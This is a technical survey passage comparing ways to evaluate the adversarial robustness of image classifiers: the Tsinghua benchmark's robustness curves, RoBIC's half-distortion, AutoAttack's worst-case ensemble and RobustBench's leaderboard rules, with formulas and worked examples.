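MIM and DIM, designed to transfer better, were no more effective than plain BIM on CIFAR-10. Against ResNet-56 they did slightly worse, leaving accuracy at 71.5% and 73.3%. On ImageNet, where the substitute was a ResNet-152, both lowered accuracy more than BIM and FGSM did. Dong and colleagues suggested image size as a possible reason. ImageNet pictures have many more color values, which gives BIM more room to fit its perturbation to quirks of the substitute that other models don't share. MIM's momentum and DIM's random resizing counteract this.

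That explanation may be right, but the CIFAR-10 substitutes were also adversarially trained, while the ImageNet substitute, ResNet-152, was apparently an ordinary network. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained network may have fewer quirks to begin with, which would leave MIM and DIM little to improve whatever the image size. Rerunning the CIFAR-10 attacks from an ordinary substitute, or the ImageNet attacks from an adversarially trained one, would help distinguish the two explanations.

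## Robustness curves compared with a single perturbation budget

Before 2020, papers on defenses usually summed up a model's robustness in one number, either its accuracy under attack at a chosen perturbation budget, such as 8/255, or the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. Dong and colleagues argued that neither number is enough to compare two models, and asked researchers to publish two robustness curves instead, one against the perturbation budget and one against the strength of the attack. Existing attack software did not produce these curves, which was one reason they built RealSafe.

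### Accuracy and attack success rate

Let *A*ε(*x*) be the picture that an attack makes from *x* without exceeding the budget ε. The model's accuracy against the attack is the share of the *N* test images that it still labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(A_\varepsilon(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The success rate of an untargeted attack covers only the *M* images that the model labeled correctly to begin with:

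$$\mathrm{Asr}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ and } \ C(A_\varepsilon(x_i))\ne y_i\big]$$

For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of all *N* images that end up with the label the attacker wanted, *y\**:

$$\mathrm{Asr}_{\mathrm{targeted}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(A_\varepsilon(x_i))=y_i^{*}\big]$$

Two defenses can differ much more in accuracy than in attack success rate on the same test. Under BIM at 8/255, PGD-AT has 48.3% accuracy and Convex has 34.3%, a gap of 14 points. Before the attack, their accuracies were 87.3% and 66.3%. If BIM never turns a wrong label into a right one, its success rate is about 45% against PGD-AT and 48% against Convex, a gap of less than 4 points.

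### Accuracy against perturbation budget

A tester could draw the first curve by repeating the whole attack at every budget on the horizontal axis. The Tsinghua team instead looked for the smallest successful budget for each image, using a binary search:

1. If the model mislabels the unaltered picture, record a budget of 0.
2. Otherwise, take a range of budgets and run the attack at its midpoint. If the attack succeeds, keep the lower half of the range. If it fails, keep the upper half.
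3. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and record the smallest budget that worked.
4. For each ε on the axis, count the images whose recorded budget is larger than ε.

If *d* is the recorded budget for an image, the curve is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i>\varepsilon\big]$$

Suppose an attack fools the model on a picture with a perturbation of 11 brightness levels or more, and the search range starts as 0 to 32. The tester runs the attack at 16 levels (it works), 8 (it fails), 12 (it works), 10 (it fails) and 11 (it works), and records 11. DeepFool and C&W don't need this outer search.

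White-box BIM takes 20 steps at every budget ε, each of size 0.15ε. At a budget of 8 levels, each step is 1.2 levels, so the 20 steps can cover up to 24 levels, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16. Dong and colleagues used only 10 steps per budget for transferred BIM.

The binary search assumes, though the paper does not say so, that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. This is true of adversarial examples themselves, because a picture within 8 levels of the original is also within 12, but it may not be true of a particular attack. FGSM moves every value by exactly the full budget, so it can jump over a small region of wrong labels. If it fools the model at budgets of 3 to 5 levels, fails from 6 to 12, and works again from 13, a binary search between 0 and 16 would fail at 8, search only larger budgets, and record 13 instead of 3. For FGSM, the team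 ran a line search before the binary search, which reduces this risk.

Recording one budget per image also means that the curve can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, whatever the attack does. Athalye and colleagues had advised testers to be suspicious when a larger budget makes an attack less successful, but a curve drawn this way cannot show that. The other check, whether accuracy reaches zero at very large budgets, still works.

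### Two models and three rankings

Here is an invented example with ten images. The smallest successful budgets, in units of 1/255, are:

- Model A: 0, 2, 4, 6, 10, 14, 20, 30, 40, 50
- Model B: 0, 0, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14

At 8/255, six of model A's budgets are larger than 8, so its accuracy is 60%. Eight of model B's are, so its accuracy is 80%. The same count at other budgets gives these points on the two curves:

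| Budget (× 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

A paper that tested only at 8/255 would report B as the better model by 20 points, but A leads by 40 at 16/255. A also leads with no attack, so the order changes twice as the budget grows. The median budgets, 12 for A and 10.5 for B, slightly favor A.

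The older measures are both single points on these curves. Accuracy at a fixed budget is the height of the curve at that budget, and the median is the budget at which the curve passes 50%. Neither shows that B collapses completely between 9 and 14 levels, or that A has a few images that are very hard to attack and several that are very easy. But if an attacker can't exceed 8 levels, B's collapse is irrelevant and 80% against 60% is the right comparison.

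### Accuracy against attack strength

The second curve holds the budget fixed and varies the attacker's effort, measured in iterations or, for attacks that query the model, in queries. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 1.0 for ℓ2 attacks. Dong and colleagues give the example of two defenses that both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. They call the second more resistant, while acknowledging that both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

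As with the randomized defenses, this resistance gives some protection against an attacker who can only send queries, but one who has the model's parameters can easily run another 90 iterations.

The curve also makes it easy to check whether more iterations would change the result, as Carlini and colleagues had recommended. If accuracy is still falling at the last iteration, the reported figure is too high.

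Accuracy depends on both the perturbation budget and the attack effort, but each curve varies only one of them. A budget curve made with 20 steps doesn't show what accuracy would be with 200 steps at the same budgets, and a strength curve at 8/255 doesn't show how much effort an attack needs at 4/255.

### TRADES and PGD-AT

The team's main example of a change in ranking comes from the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, TRADES and PGD-AT. Against white-box attacks, TRADES is more accurate than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. Neither older measure shows this reversal. TRADES does better on both, with higher accuracy under BIM at 8/255 and a larger median perturbation (0.037 compared with 0.030).

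One objection to the comparison at 0.15 is that this budget is almost five times the roughly 0.031 for which both models were designed. It lets an attacker change every color value by up to 38 levels in either direction. Dong and colleagues describe adversarial examples as changes that people are assumed not to notice, but changes of this size would often be visible. TRADES already misclassifies half of the test images at 0.037, so the reversal at 0.15 concerns a minority of images under an attack that few defenders had in mind.

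Later evidence supports this. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared three models under PGD and found that robustness did not carry over from one budget to another because the training and test conditions did not match. How a model trained at 0.031 performs at 0.15 is therefore a poor guide to how it performs at 0.031. On these results, TRADES is still the better of the two models for an 8/255 threat, unless accuracy on clean images matters more.

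PGD-AT is slightly more accurate than TRADES on clean images but less accurate under attack at 8/255, so their robustness curves must cross somewhere below 8/255. That crossing lies within any sensible threat model, but a table with columns for clean accuracy and accuracy under attack would show it just as well.

The case for curves is stronger when models were trained for different budgets. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the Tsinghua group's later ImageNet benchmark, compared two versions of the same 152-layer network, one trained at 4/255 and the other at 16/255. The first was more accurate when attacked at 4/255, and the second was more accurate at 8/255. Both test budgets are common, so a researcher could reverse the result by choosing one over the other.

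### The dispute over Transformers

Two studies from 2021 gave conflicting results on whether Transformers withstand adversarial attacks better than convolutional neural networks (CNNs). CNNs pass small filters over a picture, while Transformers cut the picture into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. Tang and colleagues found that Transformers were more robust, but Mahmood and colleagues found no such advantage. According to Liu and colleagues, the results conflict because the two teams used different budgets.

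Networks without adversarial training fail at tiny perturbations. In the 2020 benchmark, BIM fooled the undefended ResNet-56 on half of the test images with a change of 0.002 or less, about half a brightness level. It is plausible that two such networks would differ clearly at a very small budget but both have 0% accuracy by 8/255, so a test at 8/255 alone would show no difference.

But Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation by rerunning the two studies at matching budgets, and differing budgets may not fully explain the disagreement. In their curves, several Transformers lose accuracy unusually fast as the budget grows, while another Transformer, ViT, is the most robust at large budgets. Two teams that picked different Transformers could therefore disagree even at the same budget. Curves for all the models would help separate these explanations by showing whether the ranking of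 the same two networks changes with the budget.

### Weak attacks and separate curves

A robustness curve gives more information than a single accuracy figure, but a weak attack inflates every point on it. ADP matched PGD-AT at 8/255 under FGSM but not under BIM, and it would have looked nearly as good as PGD-AT on an FGSM curve too. Its median perturbation was 0.037 under FGSM, close to PGD-AT's 0.039, but only 0.008 under BIM.

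A smooth, gentle decline does not prevent this mistake. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a defense based on filtered transformations of the input. In one test, which uses PGD attacks that do not take the defense into account, accuracy falls slowly, from 76.1% at 2/255 to 68.3% at 8/255, and is still 58.6% at 20/255. The paper rightly labels these numbers an upper bound, warns that they can overestimate security, and reports separate tests with adaptive attacks. Without that warning, the five points on the curve would suggest a very robust model.

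The 2020 curves also show each attack separately, as the benchmark's main table does, so none of them gives the model's accuracy against all the attacks combined. In an invented example with four images, attack 1 needs budgets of 3, 12, 5 and 20 levels to fool the model, and attack 2 needs 12, 4, 15 and 6. At 8 levels, each attack fools the model on two of the four images, so both curves show 50% accuracy. Together the attacks fool it on all four, so the combined accuracy is 0%. Taking the lower of the two curves would still give 50%.

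The remedy is to take the minimum for each image before drawing anything:

$$d_i^{\min}=\min_{a}\, d_i^{(a)}$$

Here *d* with the superscript *a* is the smallest budget at which attack *a* succeeds on image *i*. The Tsinghua method already produces these numbers, so combining attacks with the same norm and goal would have needed no further attack runs. The combined curve would be a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

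### RoBIC and the cost of curves

Computing a robustness curve takes more work than testing at a single perturbation budget. In the binary search above, five runs of BIM with 20 steps each take 100 gradient computations per picture, compared with 20 at a single budget. NATTACK, a score-based attack, uses up to 20,000 queries per run, so five runs can take 100,000 queries per picture, or a billion to test one model on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

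A group in Rennes proposed to keep some of the curve's information in a single number and to compute it quickly. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, measure the distortion *D* between an adversarial picture and its original as the root-mean-square change per color value, on the 0–255 scale. After looking at many curves, they concluded that accuracy η falls roughly like radioactivity:

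$$\eta(D)=\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}$$

Their score is the half-distortion, the distortion at which accuracy has dropped to half of its clean value:

$$\eta(D_{1/2})=\frac{\eta(0)}{2},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

A standard ResNet-50 with 77.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet had a white-box half-distortion of 0.10. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 60.8% clean accuracy and a half-distortion of 2.56. By the formula, the adversarially trained model's accuracy falls to 30.4% at a distortion of 2.56, while the standard model's is close to zero. RoBIC gives a separate half-distortion for a decision-based black-box attack, which was 2.77 for the standard model and 9.88 for the adversarially trained one.

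The half-distortion avoids an arbitrary budget because the budget is, in effect, determined separately for each model. It is still one point on a curve. In the ten-image example, accuracy falls to half its clean value or below at 14 levels for model A and 11 for model B, so A scores higher, and the score doesn't show B's lead at 8 levels. The score also ignores clean accuracy by design, so the two have to be read together.

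The exponential shape is an empirical finding for root-mean-square distortion on ImageNet, where the average *R*² is 99%. It can't hold exactly for both TRADES and PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, because two exponential curves cross at most once and these cross at least twice. PGD-AT is ahead on clean images, TRADES is ahead at a budget of 0.05, and PGD-AT is ahead again at 0.15.

Maho and colleagues also questioned how other benchmarks measure small perturbations, because image files store brightness in whole levels, while most attacks output fractional values that rounding can erase. DeepDefense's median perturbation under BIM in the 2020 benchmark was 0.001, a quarter of a level, so ordinary rounding would restore the original image. The far left of such a robustness curve describes numbers fed directly into a network, not image files that an attacker could upload.

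Their comparison of benchmarks gives the average time for one ImageNet picture on a ResNet-50:

| Benchmark | Attacks | Measure | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBIC | 1 white-box, 1 black-box | half-distortion, ℓ2 | 43 s |
| RobustBench | 3 white-box, 1 black-box | success rate at a fixed budget | 48 s |
| ADBD | 1 black-box | ℓ∞ distance | 360 s |
| RobustVision | 6 white-box, 5 black-box | median ℓ2 distance | 200 s |
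| ARES | 5 white-box, 10 black-box | success rate against budget or queries | "Too long" |

The paper supports its verdict on ARES with no measurement, and it is careless about ARES elsewhere. The text lists 11 attacks for ARES, but the table lists 15. The paper also claims that benchmarks of this kind are too slow for ImageNet and run only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, although the Tsinghua team had tested eight ImageNet models. The complaint about speed is still fair, because that team used only 1,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Liu and colleagues did the same for their white-box tests in 2023, explaining that running all the images would take an enormous amount of computation.

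### Testing over many budgets since 2024

Researchers have kept using budget curves, to compare both models and attacks. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) plots the error rate against the perturbation budget for networks of increasing size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the curves to judge attacks, rating an attack as more effective when it leaves a smaller area under the model's accuracy curve.

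*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough recent case against using a single budget. It ranks 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten different budgets with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across these budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

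They also proposed a ranking that needs no reference budget. For each image they take the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a set, draw the resulting curve, and compute the area under it. They then divide by the area for an imaginary best defense, which on each image does as well as the best real model in the comparison:

$$\mathrm{DOI}=\frac{\text{area under the model's curve}}{\text{area under the best-defense curve}}$$

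DOI stands for Defense Optimality Index. The area under one of these curves is the average of the smallest budget that succeeds on each image, which is 17.6 for model A and 9.0 for model B. If the ten images are in the same order in both lists, the area under the best-defense curve is 18.4, so A's DOI is 96% and B's is 49%.

That result is very different from 60% against 80% at 8/255, and it comes mostly from budgets that an attacker may never use. The three images with budgets of 30, 40 and 50 make up two thirds of A's area. If we stop counting at 12 levels, the areas are 8.2 for A and 8.7 for B, so B ranks higher. An area measure replaces the choice of a budget with the choice of an upper limit. Scionis and colleagues set the limit where the best-defense curve reaches zero, so it depends on the hardest image in the test.

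In their data, the choice of measure matters little for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the most familiar setting. The 20 models rank almost identically by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 and by DOI, and no model moves by more than two places. The rankings differ much more under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 perturbations, which are limited by the sum of all changes, is 14th by accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and third by DOI. Most of the other models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 ranking compares models prepared for different threats.

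As in the earlier cases, one well-chosen test budget usually puts models in about the right order if they were trained for the same norm and similar budgets. When their training differs, which model ranks first can depend on the test budget, so the robustness curve is worth the extra computation.

The computation needed for a complete curve has also fallen for white-box attacks. The largest attack set of Scionis and colleagues uses 12,000 forward and backward passes per image for a complete curve. AutoAttack used up to about 6,700 per image for a single ℓ∞ budget on the 13 models they held back for testing. The complete curve is slightly less exact at AutoAttack's budget, where it leaves ℓ∞ accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. A tester can also begin with 4,000 passes and stop if the new model's curve lies below that of an established one, because further attacks can only lower the new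 model's curve.

These savings do not extend to everything the Tsinghua team plotted. The attack sets contain only gradient-based white-box attacks, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge do not faithfully evaluate defenses with obfuscated gradients. Testing such defenses still requires adaptive or black-box attacks, and plotting a full curve with query attacks still requires many queries.

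## AutoAttack and RobustBench: worst-case accuracy at a fixed budget

Three months after the Tsinghua preprint, Croce and Hein (2020), at the University of Tübingen, proposed a different way to make robustness figures more reliable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they kept the single perturbation budget that most papers used and focused on the attack. They observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could overestimate their own defenses, and attributed this to the lack of a test that works reliably without tuning for each new defense. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so two people who test the same model at the same budget should get almost the same figure.

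### APGD and its step size

PGD requires a step size, and a poor choice makes the attack weak. Croce and Hein also found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer often achieves little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the attack.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, as wide as the whole allowed range. At a budget of 8 levels, that is 16 levels. Each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD stops to check its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

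- Fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best image it has found. Its large early steps search the whole allowed region, and its smaller later steps refine the best candidate. The user sets only the number of iterations.

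Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving 54.00% accuracy and the PGD version that was most often best leaving 54.84%. APGD's main benefit is therefore that nobody has to tune the step size, which many earlier tests set badly.

### The DLR loss

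PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss. A network first gives each label *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a picture with true label *y*, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_{j}e^{z_j}$$

When the network is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of this loss is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. A defense can cause this without making the network more robust. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 4 for three labels give the top label a probability of about 88%. Multiplying all three by 100 changes no prediction, but it brings the top label's probability so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, and the attacker gets no gradient.

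Croce and Hein designed a loss that stays the same when all the logits grow or shrink together. They called it the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

"1st" and "3rd" mark the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the highest logit among the other labels minus the true label's logit. Dividing by another difference between logits makes the loss independent of their scale. In the example, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −1/3 before and after the multiplication. The loss is negative when the network's answer is right and positive when it is wrong.

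AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the picture toward a chosen wrong label *t*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_{t}(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{\text{1st}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\text{3rd}}+z_{\text{4th}})}$$

For each picture, it runs this attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. That covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

One model in the study, from a 2020 paper by Pang, Zhu and colleagues in the Tsinghua group, shows how much the choice of attack loss can matter. Its accuracy was 93.52% on clean images, 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. The cross-entropy result alone would have made it by far the best CIFAR-10 defense in the study.

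### FAB, Square Attack and the order of the attacks

The other two attacks were already available. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its targeted version treats the boundary between the true label and one wrong label as flat. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every label at every step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. AutoAttack therefore runs the targeted version, again with nine target labels.

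Square Attack is a score-based attack that tries random changes to an image and keeps those that help. It never estimates a gradient, so obfuscated gradients don't affect it. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

The four attacks run in order: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR, FAB, and Square Attack. Each one tries only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. This saves time without affecting the result, because a single successful attack on an image counts as a failure for the model. AutoAttack thus reports the worst case across the four attacks for each image, which Carlini and colleagues had recommended but the Tsinghua team did not do in its main table. An image that survives all four goes through 1,900 iterations of the white-box attacks and 5,000 Square Attack queries.

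### How far published accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer for the same image. For 48 of them, it produced a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception was a model whose developers had attacked it using PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

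For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged each APGD gradient over 20 random draws, as in EOT. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of these defenses, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

None of the four attacks would have been enough on its own. On the model where it did worst, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did. The gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted DLR. Using several attacks protects the tester when one of them fails badly on an unusual model.

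AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one network trained on handwritten digits, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overstated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. That network was trained to make such proofs possible, and no comparable check exists for most of the other networks.

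### TRADES and PGD-AT in both tests

Croce and Hein also tested TRADES and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, called PGD-AT in the Tsinghua benchmark. The table shows their results beside the Tsinghua figures.

| Test | TRADES | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, Tsinghua | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| Clean accuracy, Croce and Hein | 84.92% | 87.14% |
| BIM, Tsinghua | 56.8% | 48.3% |
| NATTACK, Tsinghua | 55.8% | 48.6% |
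| APGD, cross-entropy | 55.28% | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.10% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 53.45% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack, all four combined | 53.08% | 44.04% |

The two clean accuracies for TRADES match, which suggests that both teams tested the same released weights. If so, the Tsinghua benchmark overstated the model's robust accuracy under BIM by at least 3.7 points, or about 370 test images. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the Tsinghua team used a budget of 8/255, slightly more than Croce and Hein's 0.031.

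The TRADES rows also show where the difference comes from. Replacing 20 steps of BIM with 100 steps of APGD on the same loss lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and switching to the targeted DLR loss lowers it by another 2.2. The other three attacks together break only two more images out of 10,000.

The targeted DLR attack also leaves TRADES with accuracy 2.7 points lower than NATTACK does. NATTACK had outperformed BIM on TRADES in the Tsinghua tests because BIM was too weak, and nothing suggests that TRADES masks its gradients.

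The comparison is less certain for PGD-AT. The clean accuracies, 87.14% and 87.3%, differ by more than rounding. Croce and Hein also list 47.04% as the originally reported robust accuracy for this network, while the paper by Mądry and colleagues gives 45.8%. The two teams probably tested different weights trained by the same method, so the 4.3-point gap between 48.3% and 44.04% reflects differences in both the attacks and the weights.

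TRADES still led PGD-AT by 8.5 points under the Tsinghua team's BIM and by 9.0 under AutoAttack. The Tsinghua figures were too high, but the error hardly changed the gap between these two models.

### The rules of RobustBench

AutoAttack made it practical to compare many models on equal terms. Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of downloadable models. The team came from Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton. By the 2021 revision of their paper, the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations.

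Each ranking uses the same budget for all its models. The budget for ℓ∞ attacks is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the budget for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers, where they had been chosen so that a perturbation should not change what a picture shows. They also wanted to test each model against the threat it had been trained for. The ImageNet test uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images.

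The leaderboard excludes three kinds of models:

- Models whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on these, and BPDA has to be adapted to each one.
- Models that make random choices. EOT often works against them but not always, and robust accuracy itself becomes ambiguous when the same picture can get different labels.
- Models that solve an optimization problem for every picture they classify. Attackers usually need a specially designed loss for each of these.

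The defenses that RobustBench excludes often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The team preferred reliable figures for fewer models, but acknowledged that its rules could discourage research on the excluded defenses. It promised to relax the rules if someone found a standard test that works for these defenses.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of some permitted models. One such defense, k-winners-take-all, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop after the white-box attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks, and the leaderboard marks the model as possibly unreliable.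 In 2021, the k-winners-take-all model was the only one marked.

Anyone may also submit an adaptive attack. If it lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, an additional attack had lowered accuracy by 0.06 points or less.

Developers who enter a model must have a public paper and share the weights with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Temporary entries without weights carry the label "unverified". On a single V100 graphics card, the evaluation took 11.8 hours for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ and 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network. Repeating it with different random seeds hardly changed the results.

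### The criticism of the Tsinghua study

In a short passage on earlier benchmarks, Croce and colleagues listed what they saw as faults in the 2020 Tsinghua study. Readers can check each criticism against the study's preprint and tables.

They wrote that the study had tested few defenses, only three for ℓ∞ and two for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. That count is correct for models designed for one of those norms: PGD-AT, TRADES and Convex for ℓ∞, and DeepDefense and RSE for ℓ2. It leaves out the two general-purpose CIFAR-10 defenses and all seven defended ImageNet models. Even with those included, the study's 14 defended models are few compared with the 63 that RobustBench listed for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 in 2021.

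Croce and colleagues are partly right that the study lacked some of the best defenses. They cite four missing papers, but two of these, from October 2020 and March 2021, came out after the Tsinghua paper had appeared at CVPR. The other two were published in 2019. Their models kept 59.53% and 54.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than TRADES, so the Tsinghua benchmark did not include the most robust CIFAR-10 models of its time. Both 2019 papers build on adversarial training, one with extra data and the other with pre-training, so adding them would have strengthened the Tsinghua finding that adversarial training works best.

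The absence of FAB and MultiTargeted, which Croce and colleagues pointed out, matters more. MultiTargeted, which runs PGD against each wrong label in turn, had appeared as a preprint two months before the Tsinghua preprint. FAB alone reduced TRADES to 53.45% accuracy, more than three points below the lowest white-box figure in the Tsinghua table. Dong and colleagues did run targeted attacks, but each aimed at one random wrong label per image, and the team did not combine them with the untargeted ones.

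Croce and colleagues also said that in a few cases, which they did not name, the study suggested more robustness than the original papers had claimed. PGD-AT is probably one, since its accuracy under BIM was 2.5 points above the figure in the paper by Mądry and colleagues. TRADES is a borderline case. Its accuracy under BIM was 56.8%, slightly above the 56.43% originally reported, but its accuracy under NATTACK was 55.8%, so the lowest figure in its row does not exceed the original claim.

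The Tsinghua team did not restrict the kinds of models it tested. The RobustBench rules would exclude 6 of its 16 models: both JPEG models, Bit-Red, RSE, R&P and RandMix. The team included such defenses deliberately, and without them it would have had no finding about randomization and query attacks. But RSE also shows why Croce and colleagues were worried, since its accuracy ranged from 23.5% to 79.7% depending on the attack.

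Before RobustBench existed, Dong and colleagues argued in the Tsinghua paper that comparing two models at one budget cannot show which is better over a range of budgets. The objection applies to RobustBench, but its team partly avoids the problem by grouping models according to the threat they were trained for, since one budget usually ranks such models in about the right order. However, the leaderboard includes a model by Ding and colleagues whose training adapts the budget to each image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 41.44%, lower than that of PGD-AT. Croce and colleagues add a footnote on the aims of such models, but a reader would need a robustness curve to see whether this one does better at other budgets.

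### The two methods compared

| | Tsinghua benchmark, 2020 | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 methods, 15 counting white-box and transfer versions separately | The 4 attacks in AutoAttack, plus submitted adaptive attacks |
| Aggregation | A separate result for each attack | A picture counts as a failure if any attack succeeds |
| Budgets | A curve over many budgets | One per ranking: 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10, 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet |
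| Attacker's access | White-box, transfer-based, score-based and decision-based | White-box; Square Attack uses only scores but serves as a check |
| Eligible models | Any kind with released code and weights | No zero gradients, random choices or optimization loops |
| Cost | Up to 20,000 queries per picture in each score-based run, repeated for several budgets | 1.6 to 15.1 hours per model in four timed examples |
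| Updating | One set of published results, with code for others to extend | Open to new models and attacks |

Some of these differences arise because the two teams had different attackers in mind. A company that keeps its model secret may want to know how many queries an attacker would need, and the leaderboard doesn't give that number. AutoAttack runs Square Attack only on the images that the white-box attacks failed to break, so its combined figure can't be read as accuracy against an attacker who can only send queries. The Tsinghua curves show how robustness changes with the number of queries, though with weaker attacks.

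The attack-strength curve is less clearly useful for white-box attacks. Croce and Hein say it is misleading to judge such an attack by its number of iterations, because PGD can stop improving early if its step size is poorly chosen. Two attacks with 100 iterations each can differ greatly in strength. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is stuck.

### Combining curves with a worst-case ensemble

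A worst-case ensemble such as AutoAttack makes the accuracy measured at one budget more reliable, while a robustness curve shows accuracy across many budgets. A tester can get both benefits by running the ensemble at several budgets, as Scionis and colleagues did in 2026 when they ran AutoAttack at ten.

The order of the budgets affects the computing time. Images that survive take up most of it, because they go through all four attacks. In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, and 500 of them survive AutoAttack at 8/255, 650 at 4/255 and 750 at 2/255. Three separate runs would put an image through all four attacks 1,900 times.

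A tester could instead start with the largest budget:

1. At 8/255, attack all 1,000 pictures. Record the 500 survivors as robust at the two smaller budgets as well.
2. At 4/255, attack only the other 500, of which 150 survive.
3. At 2/255, attack the remaining 350, of which 100 survive.

This gives the same three points on the curve with 750 full-length cases instead of 1,900. The accuracies are still upper bounds, because if the attack at 8/255 missed an adversarial example that was within 4/255, the tester would wrongly count that picture as robust at 4/255.

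The same approach does not work for a curve against attack strength, because each point would need its own run. APGD sets its checkpoints based on the total number of iterations, so the result halfway through a run of 100 is not the result of a run of 50.

### Detectability and image resolution

AutoAttack searches for any adversarial example within the budget, however conspicuous. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that this makes it unrealistic, because perturbations of 8/255 are so strong that a simple detector would catch almost all of them. They also argued that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, do not carry over to larger ones.

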